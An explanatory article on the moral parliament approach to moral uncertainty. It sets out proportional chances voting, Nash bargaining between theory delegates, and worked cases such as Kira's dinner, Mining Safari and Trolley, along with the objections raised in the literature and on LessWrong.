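# Proportional Chances Voting in the Moral Parliament

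## Moral uncertainty and the idea of a moral parliament

The moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do when you are unsure which moral theory is true. You imagine a parliament where each theory you take seriously has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it, and you do whatever the delegates would settle on after bargaining and voting. The method's originators prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

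Being unsure about morality is different from being unsure about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on either a restaurant meal or four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even knowing these facts, Alice is unsure whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

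Philosophers ask which option is appropriate for a person who has some credence (a degree of confidence expressed as a probability) in each of several moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues count one option as more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. Which option is appropriate depends on the person's credences, not on which theory is true, so it can differ from the option that is right under the true theory.

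Some philosophers hold that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on your beliefs about the facts, but not on your beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among them. Harman argues that moral ignorance would otherwise excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. The usual reply is that nobody can look up the true principles, and people have to decide somehow. Catholic theologians debated a version of the question of how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, when Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong and Jesuits were more permissive. The question then drew little attention until the late twentieth century.

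### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her own welfare and the curry worst. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism, on which the only permissible option is the one that produces the most welfare, but they differ over whose welfare matters. Under Human Welfare, only humans matter; under Vertebrate Welfare, pigs matter too, but the welfare of clams is negligible; and under Animal Welfare, clams matter as well. The fourth view, No Pork, is deontological, meaning it is based on duties and prohibitions rather than results, and it forbids eating pork in any circumstances.

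| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Total credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

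No dish is permissible on all four views, so Kira cannot simply play safe.

The simplest rule is *my favourite theory*, which is to choose an option that is permissible on the theory in which you have the most credence. For Kira that theory is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that doing so is wrong. The rule is easy to apply, and it never requires her to weigh one theory's values against another's. But the result depends on how you count theories. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism, the view that you should pursue only your own interests. If you divide your confidence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it, each gets 9 per cent, egoism becomes your favourite theory, and you may have to do something that you are 90 per cent sure is wrong.

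Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, answered that two theories count as versions of the same one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that, on this test, almost everyone will have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. For example, someone might have 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and the rest spread thinly over 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The 98 versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories, and the rule follows utilitarianism even where all 98 versions recommend against it.

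Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is not persuaded by that example. Anyone who feels that the 98 versions belong together has conceded that there is a sensible way to group theories, which the rule can then use. Gustafsson still gives up the rule, for a different reason. In Gustafsson's case, someone is evenly split between two theories and is about to read an argument that will shift her to 60–40 in a direction she cannot predict. Whichever way it goes, she will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory she has come to favour and 1 on the other. Under my favourite theory, she takes the risky option either way. Before she reads the argument, that plan has an expected value of 3.4 on either theory, compared with 4 for always choosing the safe option. The plan is therefore worse by the standards of both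 theories, and showing this requires no comparison between them.

*My favourite option* is a closely related rule on which one chooses the option most likely to be permissible, adding up credence across theories. The last column of the table shows these totals, and under this rule Kira orders the linguine. Splitting utilitarianism into ten theories no longer changes the result, provided the ten agree about the choice at hand. However, the rule does not account for how much is at stake. If Human Welfare is true, Kira's choice makes a modest difference to her evening. On the other views, she may be paying for the slaughter of creatures whose suffering counts, or breaking an absolute prohibition.

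MacAskill and colleagues give two further cases. In one, a theory with 51 per cent credence makes option A permissible and option B slightly wrong, while a theory with 49 per cent makes A gravely wrong and B permissible. Both favourite-based rules select A, which looks reckless. In the other, Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Of her three options, the first is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems plainly the one to take, but neither rule could select it, because Susan is certain that it is wrong.

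Gustafsson replies that saying the stakes are higher on one theory than on another assumes a common measure, which moral theories typically do not supply. This is a fair objection to the 51–49 case. It seems to have little force against Susan's case, where the third option comes close to the top on each theory's own terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, acknowledge the tension between wanting sensitivity to stakes and wanting to avoid comparisons across theories.

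The third rule accepts the comparisons. *Maximising expected choiceworthiness* requires a number for how strongly each theory favours each option, which is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. You multiply each number by your credence in the theory, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in theory 1 × choiceworthiness of A on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × choiceworthiness of A on theory 2) + …

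Kira's case comes without numbers, but Newberry and Ord think it plausible that the rule would favour the lentil curry, the only dish that avoids both the pork and the clams. Assume that the three utilitarian views value Kira's own welfare equally, that No Pork is indifferent between linguine and curry, and that the stakes for pigs are high enough to rule out the pie. Kira's extra enjoyment of the linguine then counts in its favour on views in which she has 80 per cent credence in total, and the harm to clams counts against it on a view in which she has 10 per cent. The rule favours the curry if the harm to the clams is more than eight times the extra enjoyment, so a view with 10 per cent credence can decide the outcome if its stakes are high enough.

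Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this the most popular procedure in the literature. Its defenders draw an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat uncertainty about moral propositions differently from uncertainty about any others. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that the analogy extends this far. A gambler can measure every outcome at the casino in dollars, but moral theories have no agreed common unit. It is unclear, for example, how many units of lost welfare equal one breach of an absolute ban on pork.

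Several philosophers have tried to build a common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap in value between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exchange rate between two theories then changes from one decision to the next, which can lead someone to make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Other methods of rescaling also have problems, and the question remains open.

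The other difficulty is fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human being, even if the killing is unintended. If you give that theory one chance in a thousand, a walk across a field that crushes ten insects weighs as heavily as a 1 per cent chance of killing a person, so you should probably stay at home. Unlike My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, which ignore stakes, this approach can let them outweigh everything else.

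### From theories to delegates

The parliament starts from another analogy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare a morally uncertain person to a group whose members disagree, since in both cases the parts conflict but only the whole can act. Such groups usually negotiate and vote rather than begin by constructing a common scale of value.

Kira imagines a parliament of a hundred members, with seats assigned in proportion to her credences: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Each delegate seeks the best result by the standards of the theory they represent. Delegates may trade support on one question for support on another, or propose a compromise that nobody had listed. Then they vote, and the option the parliament endorses is the appropriate one.

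Newberry and Ord argue that this arrangement avoids the worst of the earlier problems. Delegates vote as individuals, so 90 utilitarian delegates carry the same weight whether they form one party or ten parties of nine that agree on the question at hand. A theory's seats depend only on credence, so it cannot gain seats by assigning high stakes to every decision. Stakes still matter because delegates can compromise where their theory has little to lose and hold firm where it has a lot to lose. How well this works depends on whether other delegates have a reason to bargain with them.

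Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. It first appeared publicly in a blog post on 1 January 2009. Bostrom (2009) presented it as a kind of metaphor that was not exactly correct and left much undetermined, but seemed to point in the right direction. In the post's example, a person has 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, on which one should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and 90 per cent in egoism. The parliament would mostly choose what served that person's own interests, but would make concessions on the issues that matter most from a utilitarian standpoint. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and otherwise live entirely selfishly.

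The proposal then went more than a decade without a formal statement, until Newberry and Ord gave one in a 2021 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They too described the parliament as a family of possible solutions, because so much depends on the procedure the delegates follow. Before that report, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had taken up the bargaining part of the idea without the voting. Kaczmarek and colleagues have since developed their own bargaining account.

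### Why an ordinary majority vote would not do

Under majority rule, the obvious procedure and the one real parliaments use, the option with more than half the votes wins. This lets a majority faction ignore all the others, as Bostrom's own example shows. The egoist delegates hold 90 of the 100 seats and can pass whatever they like. The ten utilitarians cannot trade their votes on one issue for help on another, because the egoists never need those votes. The person therefore donates nothing to research and lives as a complete egoist.

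The same thing happens with a bare majority. In the earlier case, a 51 per cent theory makes option A permissible and B slightly wrong, while a 49 per cent theory makes A gravely wrong. The 51 delegates vote for A, and the other 49 can offer them nothing better. Once a single theory has more than half the credence, a parliament under majority rule behaves like my favourite theory and also ignores the stakes. Bundling decisions together does not help, because the same bloc wins all of them.

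A theory's influence also jumps once it holds more than half the delegates, and nothing in the person's moral outlook explains the jump. Kira's parliament has no majority party, and the 60 delegates opposed to pork can block the pie by voting together. If Kira's credence in Human Welfare rose from 40 to 51 per cent, its delegates could order the pie even if all the others objected. Small parties can also gain influence arbitrarily. With two blocs of 49 delegates and a third of 2, any two of the three make a majority, so the theory with 2 per cent credence has as much voting power as either of the large ones.

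Bostrom called the 50 per cent threshold "artificial", and the 2009 post already included a way around it, which Newberry and Ord later named proportional chances voting. Under this rule, the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery weighted by votes will pick the winner, but the parliament actually takes the option with the most votes.

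## How the voting rule works and when it produces compromise

Proportional chances voting starts with a motion, which is a question and a list of options. Newberry and Ord would set motions by common sense rather than trying to list every possible one. Delegates then negotiate, and can trade votes, add options or agree on a compromise. Afterwards, each delegate votes for one option. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so 30 votes out of 100 give it a 30 per cent chance.

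If every credence is a whole percentage, 100 delegates are enough to represent the credences exactly. A theory with a credence of 12.5 per cent can be represented by 25 delegates in a parliament of 200.

Every vote now affects the outcome, including those of a small minority. In Bostrom's example, the 90 egoist delegates can no longer ignore the 10 utilitarians, whose votes create a 10 per cent chance of something the egoists would hate, such as giving away most of the person's income. The egoists may do better by proposing a moderate donation that the utilitarians will also vote for. Newberry and Ord argue that even a party with a strong majority has a reason to make such offers, because it wants no votes in the lottery for options it considers very bad.

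Without the negotiation, the rule would amount to *random dictator*, a lottery in which one theory, drawn with probability equal to its credence, gets its favourite option. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the two are mathematically similar, since you could carry out either by drawing one ballot at random. They think "dictator" is misleading for their rule, because the winning ballot may name a compromise the voter accepted after bargaining.

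In Kira's parliament, random dictator would give the pork pie a 40 per cent chance, the linguine at least 30 per cent and the lentil curry at least 10. The No Pork delegates accept either the linguine or the curry, so their votes would decide how the other 20 per cent is divided between them. Newberry and Ord expect bargaining to lead to the curry instead. Everyone except the Human Welfare delegates has a strong reason to talk others out of voting for the pie, the Animal Welfare delegates have a similar reason to oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

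This explains why some delegates would ask for the curry, but not why the Human Welfare delegates would agree. They rank the curry last, so they prefer any chance of another dish to the certainty of curry. If dinner is the only motion and nobody can add to the menu, the other delegates have nothing to offer in exchange for all 40 votes. The Human Welfare delegates might accept the curry in return for support on another motion, or they might vote for a tastier dish without pork or clams. Newberry and Ord say that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict. To get one, you need to know what the delegates can trade and how they choose among possible deals.

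### A model of the bargaining

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe their model as quite similar to Newberry and Ord's approach. In a choice between separate options, each theory's representative holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what each will do if she wins. If they make none, the winner takes her favourite option, so the disagreement point (the outcome without a deal) is random dictator.

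A contributor to the 2014 discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, on the online forum LessWrong, had already suggested this disagreement point. It fits proportional chances voting well because delegates who have made no deal do best by voting for their favourites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also considered other disagreement points, such as doing nothing, but those would not follow from the voting rule.

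There may be many deals that everyone prefers to the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among them with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, it is the deal that maximises this product:

(value of the deal on theory 1 − value of no deal on theory 1) × (value of the deal on theory 2 − value of no deal on theory 2)

Each bracket is one side's gain from the deal, and neither gain may be negative. A third theory would add a third bracket. Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

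- Rescaling one bargainer's numbers makes no difference.
- No other possible deal is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen changes nothing.

The method needs no common scale because of the rescaling condition. Suppose one deal gives both theories a gain of 4, and another gives the first theory a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 6. The products are 16 and 12, so the method selects the first deal. If you multiply all of the second theory's numbers by 100, the products become 1,600 and 1,200, and the result is the same. Adding a constant to a theory's numbers has no effect either, because it cancels out when the gains are calculated by subtraction. Inflating a theory's stakes therefore doesn't help it in the bargaining, and it doesn't add seats either.

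However, the formula needs numbers within each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider only theories that measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. A delegate must be able to say whether a compromise is worth more than, for example, a 60 per cent chance of her favourite option. This is easy for a utilitarian but much harder for a No Pork delegate, whose theory may not specify how bad a small risk of breaking its ban would be.

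### Mining Safari

Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the model to a case they call Mining Safari. A quarry is flooding, with ten giraffes in Shaft A and twenty canaries in Shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither lets some of each survive. Partially blocking both washes debris into the shafts and kills all the animals.

Someone is unsure which of two views about the moral status of animals is correct. A canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's on the philosopher Peter Singer's view, but a quarter as much on Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view.

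| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

(The story has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving if you block neither, which would make the values 18 and 9. The calculations here keep the published 16 and 8; the higher values would make the compromise easier to reach.)

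At equal credence, the no-deal lottery is a coin toss between blocking A and blocking B, worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so both sides prefer it, and it is also the Nash bargaining solution. Neither favourite-based rule would select this option, because both views rank it second.

Kaczmarek and colleagues stop at equal credence. The remaining calculations for Mining Safari extend their example and do not come from their paper.

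If your credence in Singer's view is p, the lottery is worth 10 + 10p on Singer's view and 10 − 5p on Kagan's. The Singer delegates prefer the certainty of "neither" to the lottery only if p is below 0.6, and the Kagan delegates prefer it only if p is above 0.4. Both sides therefore prefer "neither" only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

These limits follow from a general rule. On a scale where a side's own favourite is worth 1 and the other side's favourite is worth 0, the side accepts a compromise outright only if the compromise is worth more to it than its share of the votes. Blocking neither is worth 0.6 to both sides, while the lottery is worth p to the Singer delegates and 1 − p to the Kagan delegates. A theory with 90 per cent of the delegates would need a compromise worth more than 0.9.

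The delegates can also agree to split their votes. At p = 0.8, the lottery is worth 18 on Singer's view and 6 on Kagan's, and the Singer delegates would lose by accepting "neither" for certain. Suppose instead that a fraction t of all the delegates vote for B and the rest vote for "neither". This is worth 16 + 4t on Singer's view and 8 − 3t on Kagan's, so the Nash product is (4t − 2) × (2 − 3t), which is largest at t = 7/12. In a parliament of 100, about 58 of the 80 Singer delegates vote for B and the other 22 vote for "neither", as do all 20 Kagan delegates, who would otherwise vote for A.

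| Credence in Singer's view | Value of no deal (Singer, Kagan) | Nash deal | Value of deal (Singer, Kagan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15, 7.5 | "Neither" for certain | 16, 8 |
| 60% | 16, 7 | 1/6 B, 5/6 "neither" | 16.67, 7.5 |
| 80% | 18, 6 | 7/12 B, 5/12 "neither" | 18.33, 6.25 |
| 90% | 19, 5.5 | 19/24 B, 5/24 "neither" | 19.17, 5.63 |

The Nash deal guarantees "neither" only when p is between 0.48 and 0.52. When p is between 0.52 and 0.6, the Singer delegates would accept a guarantee of "neither" if it were the only deal available, but their better bargaining position gets them some chance of B.

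In a two-sided dispute like this one, a deal is possible at every credence if the compromise's rescaled values add up to more than 1, as they do here (0.6 + 0.6). Even a very large majority can therefore gain from bargaining, though the gain can be tiny. At 90 per cent credence, the Singer delegates gain 0.17, compared with a gap of 10 between blocking A and blocking B on their view.

Some disputes allow no compromise. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man named George in front of it. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The first theory's representatives want the chance of a push to be as high as possible and the second's want it as low as possible, so they have nothing to trade, and there remains a 10 per cent chance that you push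 George.

The model also leaves open who counts as a bargainer. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory one factor in the product, whatever its credence, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that allows unequal weights. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion favored equal weights, arguing that credence has already shaped the no-deal lottery, but later pointed out that if every delegate is a separate bargainer, a theory's factor appears once for each of its delegates.

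At p = 0.8, treating every delegate as a bargainer raises the vote for B from about 58 to about 63. Giving theories equal weight also makes the result depend on how they are divided, a problem the parliament was supposed to avoid. If you divide Singer's view into two identical theories with 40 per cent credence each, the vote for B rises from 58 to 61, though nothing of moral importance has changed. Counting delegates seems to suit a parliament better, because it gives 63 however you group them.

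### Why deals must be binding

Suppose the two sides in Mining Safari have equal credence and agree to vote for "neither". Each side can then keep the agreement or vote for its favourite. The table gives the value of each result, first on Singer's view and then on Kagan's.

| | Kagan delegates keep the deal | Kagan delegates break it |
|---|---|---|
| Singer delegates keep the deal | 16, 8 | 13, 9 |
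| Singer delegates break it | 18, 6.5 | 15, 7.5 |

If the Kagan delegates keep the deal, the Singer delegates get 18 by breaking it and 16 by keeping it. If the Kagan delegates break it, the Singer delegates get 15 by breaking it too and 13 by keeping it. Each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with the original lottery, which both consider worse than the agreement.

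The problem extends beyond this example. In a parliament of a hundred, each vote moves one percentage point of probability to the option the delegate chooses, whatever everyone else does. A delegate who considers only the current vote therefore always does best by voting for her favourite. Without some way to enforce agreements, proportional chances voting gives the same result as random dictator.

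Work on lottery voting among real voters supports this conclusion. Under random ballot, each voter names one option and a randomly chosen ballot decides the outcome. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) find in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that this rule gives voters no incentive to name a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice.

The simplest solution is to stipulate that the imaginary delegates always keep their word. Kaczmarek and colleagues do this by requiring the winner of the lottery to honour any contract she has signed. Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals but do not say what enforces them, so their proposal needs the same stipulation.

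Another solution is to change the ballot. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, assume that voters can talk to each other but cannot make binding contracts. Each voter fills in two ballots, one naming a consensus option and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn favourite ballot wins. In their example, six committee members favour A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. The six cannot guarantee A by blocking C, because that gives them only a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B.

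Heitzig and Simmons prove that voters have no reason to misstate their favourite on the fall-back ballot. They also prove that if everyone prefers some option to the lottery, agreeing on such an option can be an equilibrium that no group of voters would gain by leaving. In Mining Safari at equal credence, the only such option is "neither". A Singer delegate who withholds her consensus vote now triggers the lottery, worth 15, and loses the chance to get 18 at the other side's expense.

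Their method still requires coordination. If several voters withhold their consensus votes, no single voter can restore the agreement by changing her own ballot, so a failure to agree can also be stable. The method also requires unanimity, so in a moral parliament a single delegate from an extreme theory could block a compromise that the other 99 support. It would not produce the split vote at 80 per cent credence either, because the Singer delegates prefer the lottery to "neither" and there is no other single option for everyone to name.

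Heitzig and colleagues' later method relaxes the requirement of unanimity. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a voter who rates an option 30 approves of it if fewer than 30 per cent of voters do not. Once these approvals are determined, each voter's share of the probability goes to the most widely approved option among those she approves of. A faction cannot withdraw its support and still benefit from everyone else's, because its withdrawal can cancel their approval too.

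In an example with three factions, they prove that a compromise acceptable to everyone can win for certain in equilibrium, even if one faction has more than half the votes. When a compromise suits only two factions, it can receive their combined share of the probability while the third faction's favourite keeps its own share. These results show that compromise is possible without enforceable promises, but only under voting rules that, unlike proportional chances voting, make one person's support conditional on other people's.

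### Threats between delegates

Delegates who can bind themselves to a deal might also be able to bind themselves to a threat. Suppose Singer's and Kagan's views have equal credence, and the Singer delegates announce that they will vote to partially block both shafts unless the Kagan delegates vote for B. If the Kagan delegates refuse and vote for A, there is an even chance that every animal dies. On Kagan's view, that result is worth 5, the same as blocking B for certain. If the Singer delegates demanded slightly less, the Kagan delegates would do better to give in.

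The Kagan delegates could make the same threat to get A. If both sides carried out their threats, all the animals would die, which is the worst outcome on both views.

In a 2009 comment on the original blog post, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that the imaginary parliamentarians should not engage in blackmail, but that this stipulation was not yet fully specified. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong, thought one of the main difficulties was designing delegates who do not negotiate quite like real agents, because real agents might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain leverage.

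A participant in the 2014 discussion replied that the delegates need not be intelligent. Each could follow a fixed algorithm to decide which deals to accept, and this would leave no room for inventive threats. The participant also suggested replacing the delegates with a single procedure inspired by parliaments.

The Nash model is a procedure of this kind. It calculates the no-deal outcome from each theory's favourite option, so threatening to vote for something worse has no effect on the result. This gives Bostrom's ban on blackmail a precise meaning. The model still depends on honest information, because a side could bargain for more by understating how much it values the compromise. Newberry and Ord suggest that, in an imaginary parliament, you can stipulate that no side does this.

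A drawback of a fixed algorithm is that someone has to choose it, and the parliament metaphor gives little guidance. The participant who proposed the idea conceded that finding the right quantity for an algorithm to maximise would amount to solving the problem of moral uncertainty. In Mining Safari, at least, Nash's formula and a well-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, produce the same deals at both 50 and 80 per cent credence. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain available to it.

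## Drawing the winner by lot or taking the option with the most votes

In the versions proposed by Bostrom and by Newberry and Ord, the delegates believe the winner will be drawn by lot, but no lottery is held. This arrangement is called the pretended lottery. The winner is chosen by plurality, so it needs the most votes but not more than half.

Bostrom's reason was to avoid a drawback of randomising. Suppose you have 90 per cent credence in one theory and 10 per cent in another, and their delegates cannot agree on a compromise. Each time you draw lots, you have a one in ten chance of acting on a theory you think is probably false. Over twenty such decisions, the chance of doing so at least once is 88 per cent.

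Newberry and Ord worry that a lottery will sometimes select an option that almost every delegate rejects, so the rule may look much less attractive after the draw than before it. They accept that real politicians would eventually see through the deception, but anyone imagining a parliament can stipulate that its delegates do not know that the option with the most votes always wins.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 (for the voter's least preferred option) to 100 (for the favourite). Average satisfaction was about 67 under plurality voting and 57 under random ballot. It was 61 under the Nash Lottery, a form of automatic bargaining that sets the winning probabilities by a version of Nash's formula, so the Nash Lottery recovered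 less than half of the satisfaction lost under random ballot. Simulated voters are not moral theories, so these figures are only suggestive.

Newberry and Ord say that the pretended lottery preserves the incentive to compromise and resists the tyranny of the majority. The first claim seems right, because delegates who believe in the lottery have the same reasons to bargain as delegates who face a real one, so they will make the same deals. Whether minorities keep their protection depends on those deals.

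### When the count protects a minority

If every delegate votes for the same compromise, the lottery and the count give the same result. In Mining Safari at equal credence, all 100 delegates vote to block neither shaft, so that option wins under either rule.

Bostrom's example of the egoist and the utilitarian can work in the same way, because a donation can be any size. The 90 egoist delegates would probably rather give away slightly more than a tenth of the person's income than face a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it. The 10 utilitarian delegates would prefer this too, if they value every pound donated equally. All 100 can then vote for the donation, and it wins with the most votes.

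A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* pointed out that if the option with the most votes wins, a small minority could never get its way when there are only two options and no compromise can be added as a third, although its delegates would not know this. If the winner were drawn by lot, a 10 per cent minority would win one time in ten.

The delegates may also agree to split their votes. In Mining Safari, at 80 per cent credence in Singer's view, about 58 vote for B and 42 for "neither". B wins because it has the most votes, but it is worth only 5 on Kagan's view, whereas a real lottery would have been worth 6 even without a deal. The Kagan delegates have bargained successfully, yet they get the same result as under majority rule.

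The next table compares the two rules at other credences, using the same extension of Kaczmarek and colleagues' example. Each pair of values gives Singer's view first and Kagan's second.

| Credence in Singer's view | Votes for B | Votes for "neither" | Real lottery after the deal | Plurality count after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 16, 8 | 16, 8 |
| 60% | 17 | 83 | 16.67, 7.5 | 16, 8 |
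| 70% | 38 | 62 | 17.5, 6.88 | 16, 8 |
| 80% | 58 | 42 | 18.33, 6.25 | 20, 5 |
| 90% | 79 | 21 | 19.17, 5.63 | 20, 5 |

The pretended lottery protects the Kagan delegates until Singer's view has 76 per cent of the credence. Until then the count selects "neither", whereas majority rule would select B as soon as Singer's view had more than half the credence. In part of this range, the majority does worse under the count than it would under a lottery. At 70 per cent, the Singer delegates get 16, although the lottery without any deal was worth 17 to them.

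Above 76 per cent, the minority's influence disappears. Bostrom introduced the lottery to remove an artificial threshold at 50 per cent, and in this case the count creates another one at 76. (If every delegate counts as a separate bargainer, it is at about 74.)

Heitzig and Simmons's work suggests why the problem is hard to avoid. They argue that if a deterministic voting method lets two factions secure some chance for a compromise, it also lets them make a third faction's votes irrelevant. The pretended lottery gets a majority to compromise by misinforming its delegates, but the method as a whole is still deterministic, so it cannot give a minority a proportional share of power. Split votes may also be common, since the option most likely to win under the Nash Lottery had only a 53 per cent chance on average in the simulations.

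Taking the option with the most votes can also mean ignoring enormous stakes. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion raised a version of the earlier 51–49 case in which A is slightly better than B under the more probable theory but vastly worse under the other. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins the count. Drawing the winner by lot would at least give B a 49 per cent chance.

The contributor who raised this example rejected excluding such cases, since someone might face a single important decision on their deathbed. Another participant suggested adding dummy bills, which the delegates would think were real, so that the first theory could offer its votes on those in exchange for B, but admitted that this was "quite ugly". The second theory would also be giving up A in return for nothing.

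### How similar options split the vote

Harras, a commenter, raised a different problem. Suppose five theories have 16 per cent credence each and favour five similar options, A1 to A5. Each of these theories values its own favourite at 100, the other four similar options at 99, and a very different option, X, at 0. A sixth theory, with 20 per cent credence, favours X.

| | Delegates of the five theories vote for their own favourites | Delegates of the five theories all vote for A1 |
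|---|---|---|
| Chance of X in the believed lottery | 20% | 20% |
| Value of the lottery to the theory that favours A1 | 79.36 | 80 |
| Value of the lottery to each of the other four | 79.36 | 79.20 |
| Result of the count | X wins with 20 votes; A1 to A5 have 16 each | A1 wins by 80 votes to 20 |

Delegates who believe in the lottery have almost no reason to pool their votes. Pooling would leave X's chance at 20 per cent, and four of the five theories would lose slightly if all five voted for A1. The delegates therefore vote separately, and X wins the count even though you are 80 per cent sure that it is terrible.

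This objection is serious because the pretence causes the mistake. If the delegates had known that the option with the most votes would win, they would have united behind one of the five similar options, and a real lottery would have given X only a one in five chance. Newberry and Ord introduced the count to stop an option that almost all delegates reject from winning by luck, but here it guarantees that an option four-fifths of them reject will win.

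The example also brings back the problem of how to divide theories. If ten versions of utilitarianism have 9 delegates each and favour slightly different options, egoism can win with 10 votes.

One reply in the LessWrong discussion was to allow votes only between two options at a time. Any of the five similar options would then beat X by 80 votes to 20. Someone would still have to decide which options to pair and in what order.

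The same participant suggested approval voting, in which a delegate can vote for any number of options. If each delegate approves of everything she finds tolerable, A1 to A5 receive 80 approvals each and X receives 20. But the lottery that delegates believe will pick the winner would also need new rules. If an option's chance equalled its share of all 420 approvals, X's chance would fall from 20 per cent to below 5, and adding more near-copies of A1 would reduce it further. That would weaken the minority's bargaining position for no good reason.

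Heitzig and Simmons's lottery avoids this, because each voter's share of the probability can go only to an option she approves of. X would keep its 20 per cent chance however many copies of A1 were on the ballot.

Another participant proposed elimination rounds. The option with the fewest votes drops out, and the delegates vote again until one option is left. In every round the delegates believe that this is the only vote on the issue and that a lottery will follow, so they must forget the earlier rounds. They cannot add options. When one of the five similar options drops out, its delegates can switch to another of the five, and X loses by 80 votes to 20 if it reaches the last round.

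Elimination rounds and two-option votes deal with Harras's example but make the imagined parliament more elaborate. They do not restore the protection of minorities. In Mining Safari at 80 per cent credence, B would still beat "neither" in a direct vote, because the 80 Singer delegates prefer B.

### Holding a real lottery

A real lottery would give X no more than its 20 per cent chance and would give the Kagan delegates whatever they had bargained for. The drawback is clearest in Kaczmarek and colleagues' Trolley case, where the first version of their proposal, which uses a real lottery, leaves a 10 per cent chance that you kill George by pushing him.

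Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a compromise in which you dangle George's legs over the tracks, so that he survives and the trolley kills only one of the two strangers. This would not even partly satisfy the theory that forbids the push, because it would still violate George's rights and use him as a mere means.

They give two objections to randomising here. First, what is appropriate should presumably not depend on a random process. Second, it seems implausible that killing George becomes appropriate because the 10 per cent theory won a draw, when you are still 90 per cent confident that killing him is deeply wrong. The draw gives you no evidence about morality, so it is hard to see why you should obey the result instead of reconsidering.

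The authors disagree about how much this matters. One finds randomising in cases like Trolley intuitively plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

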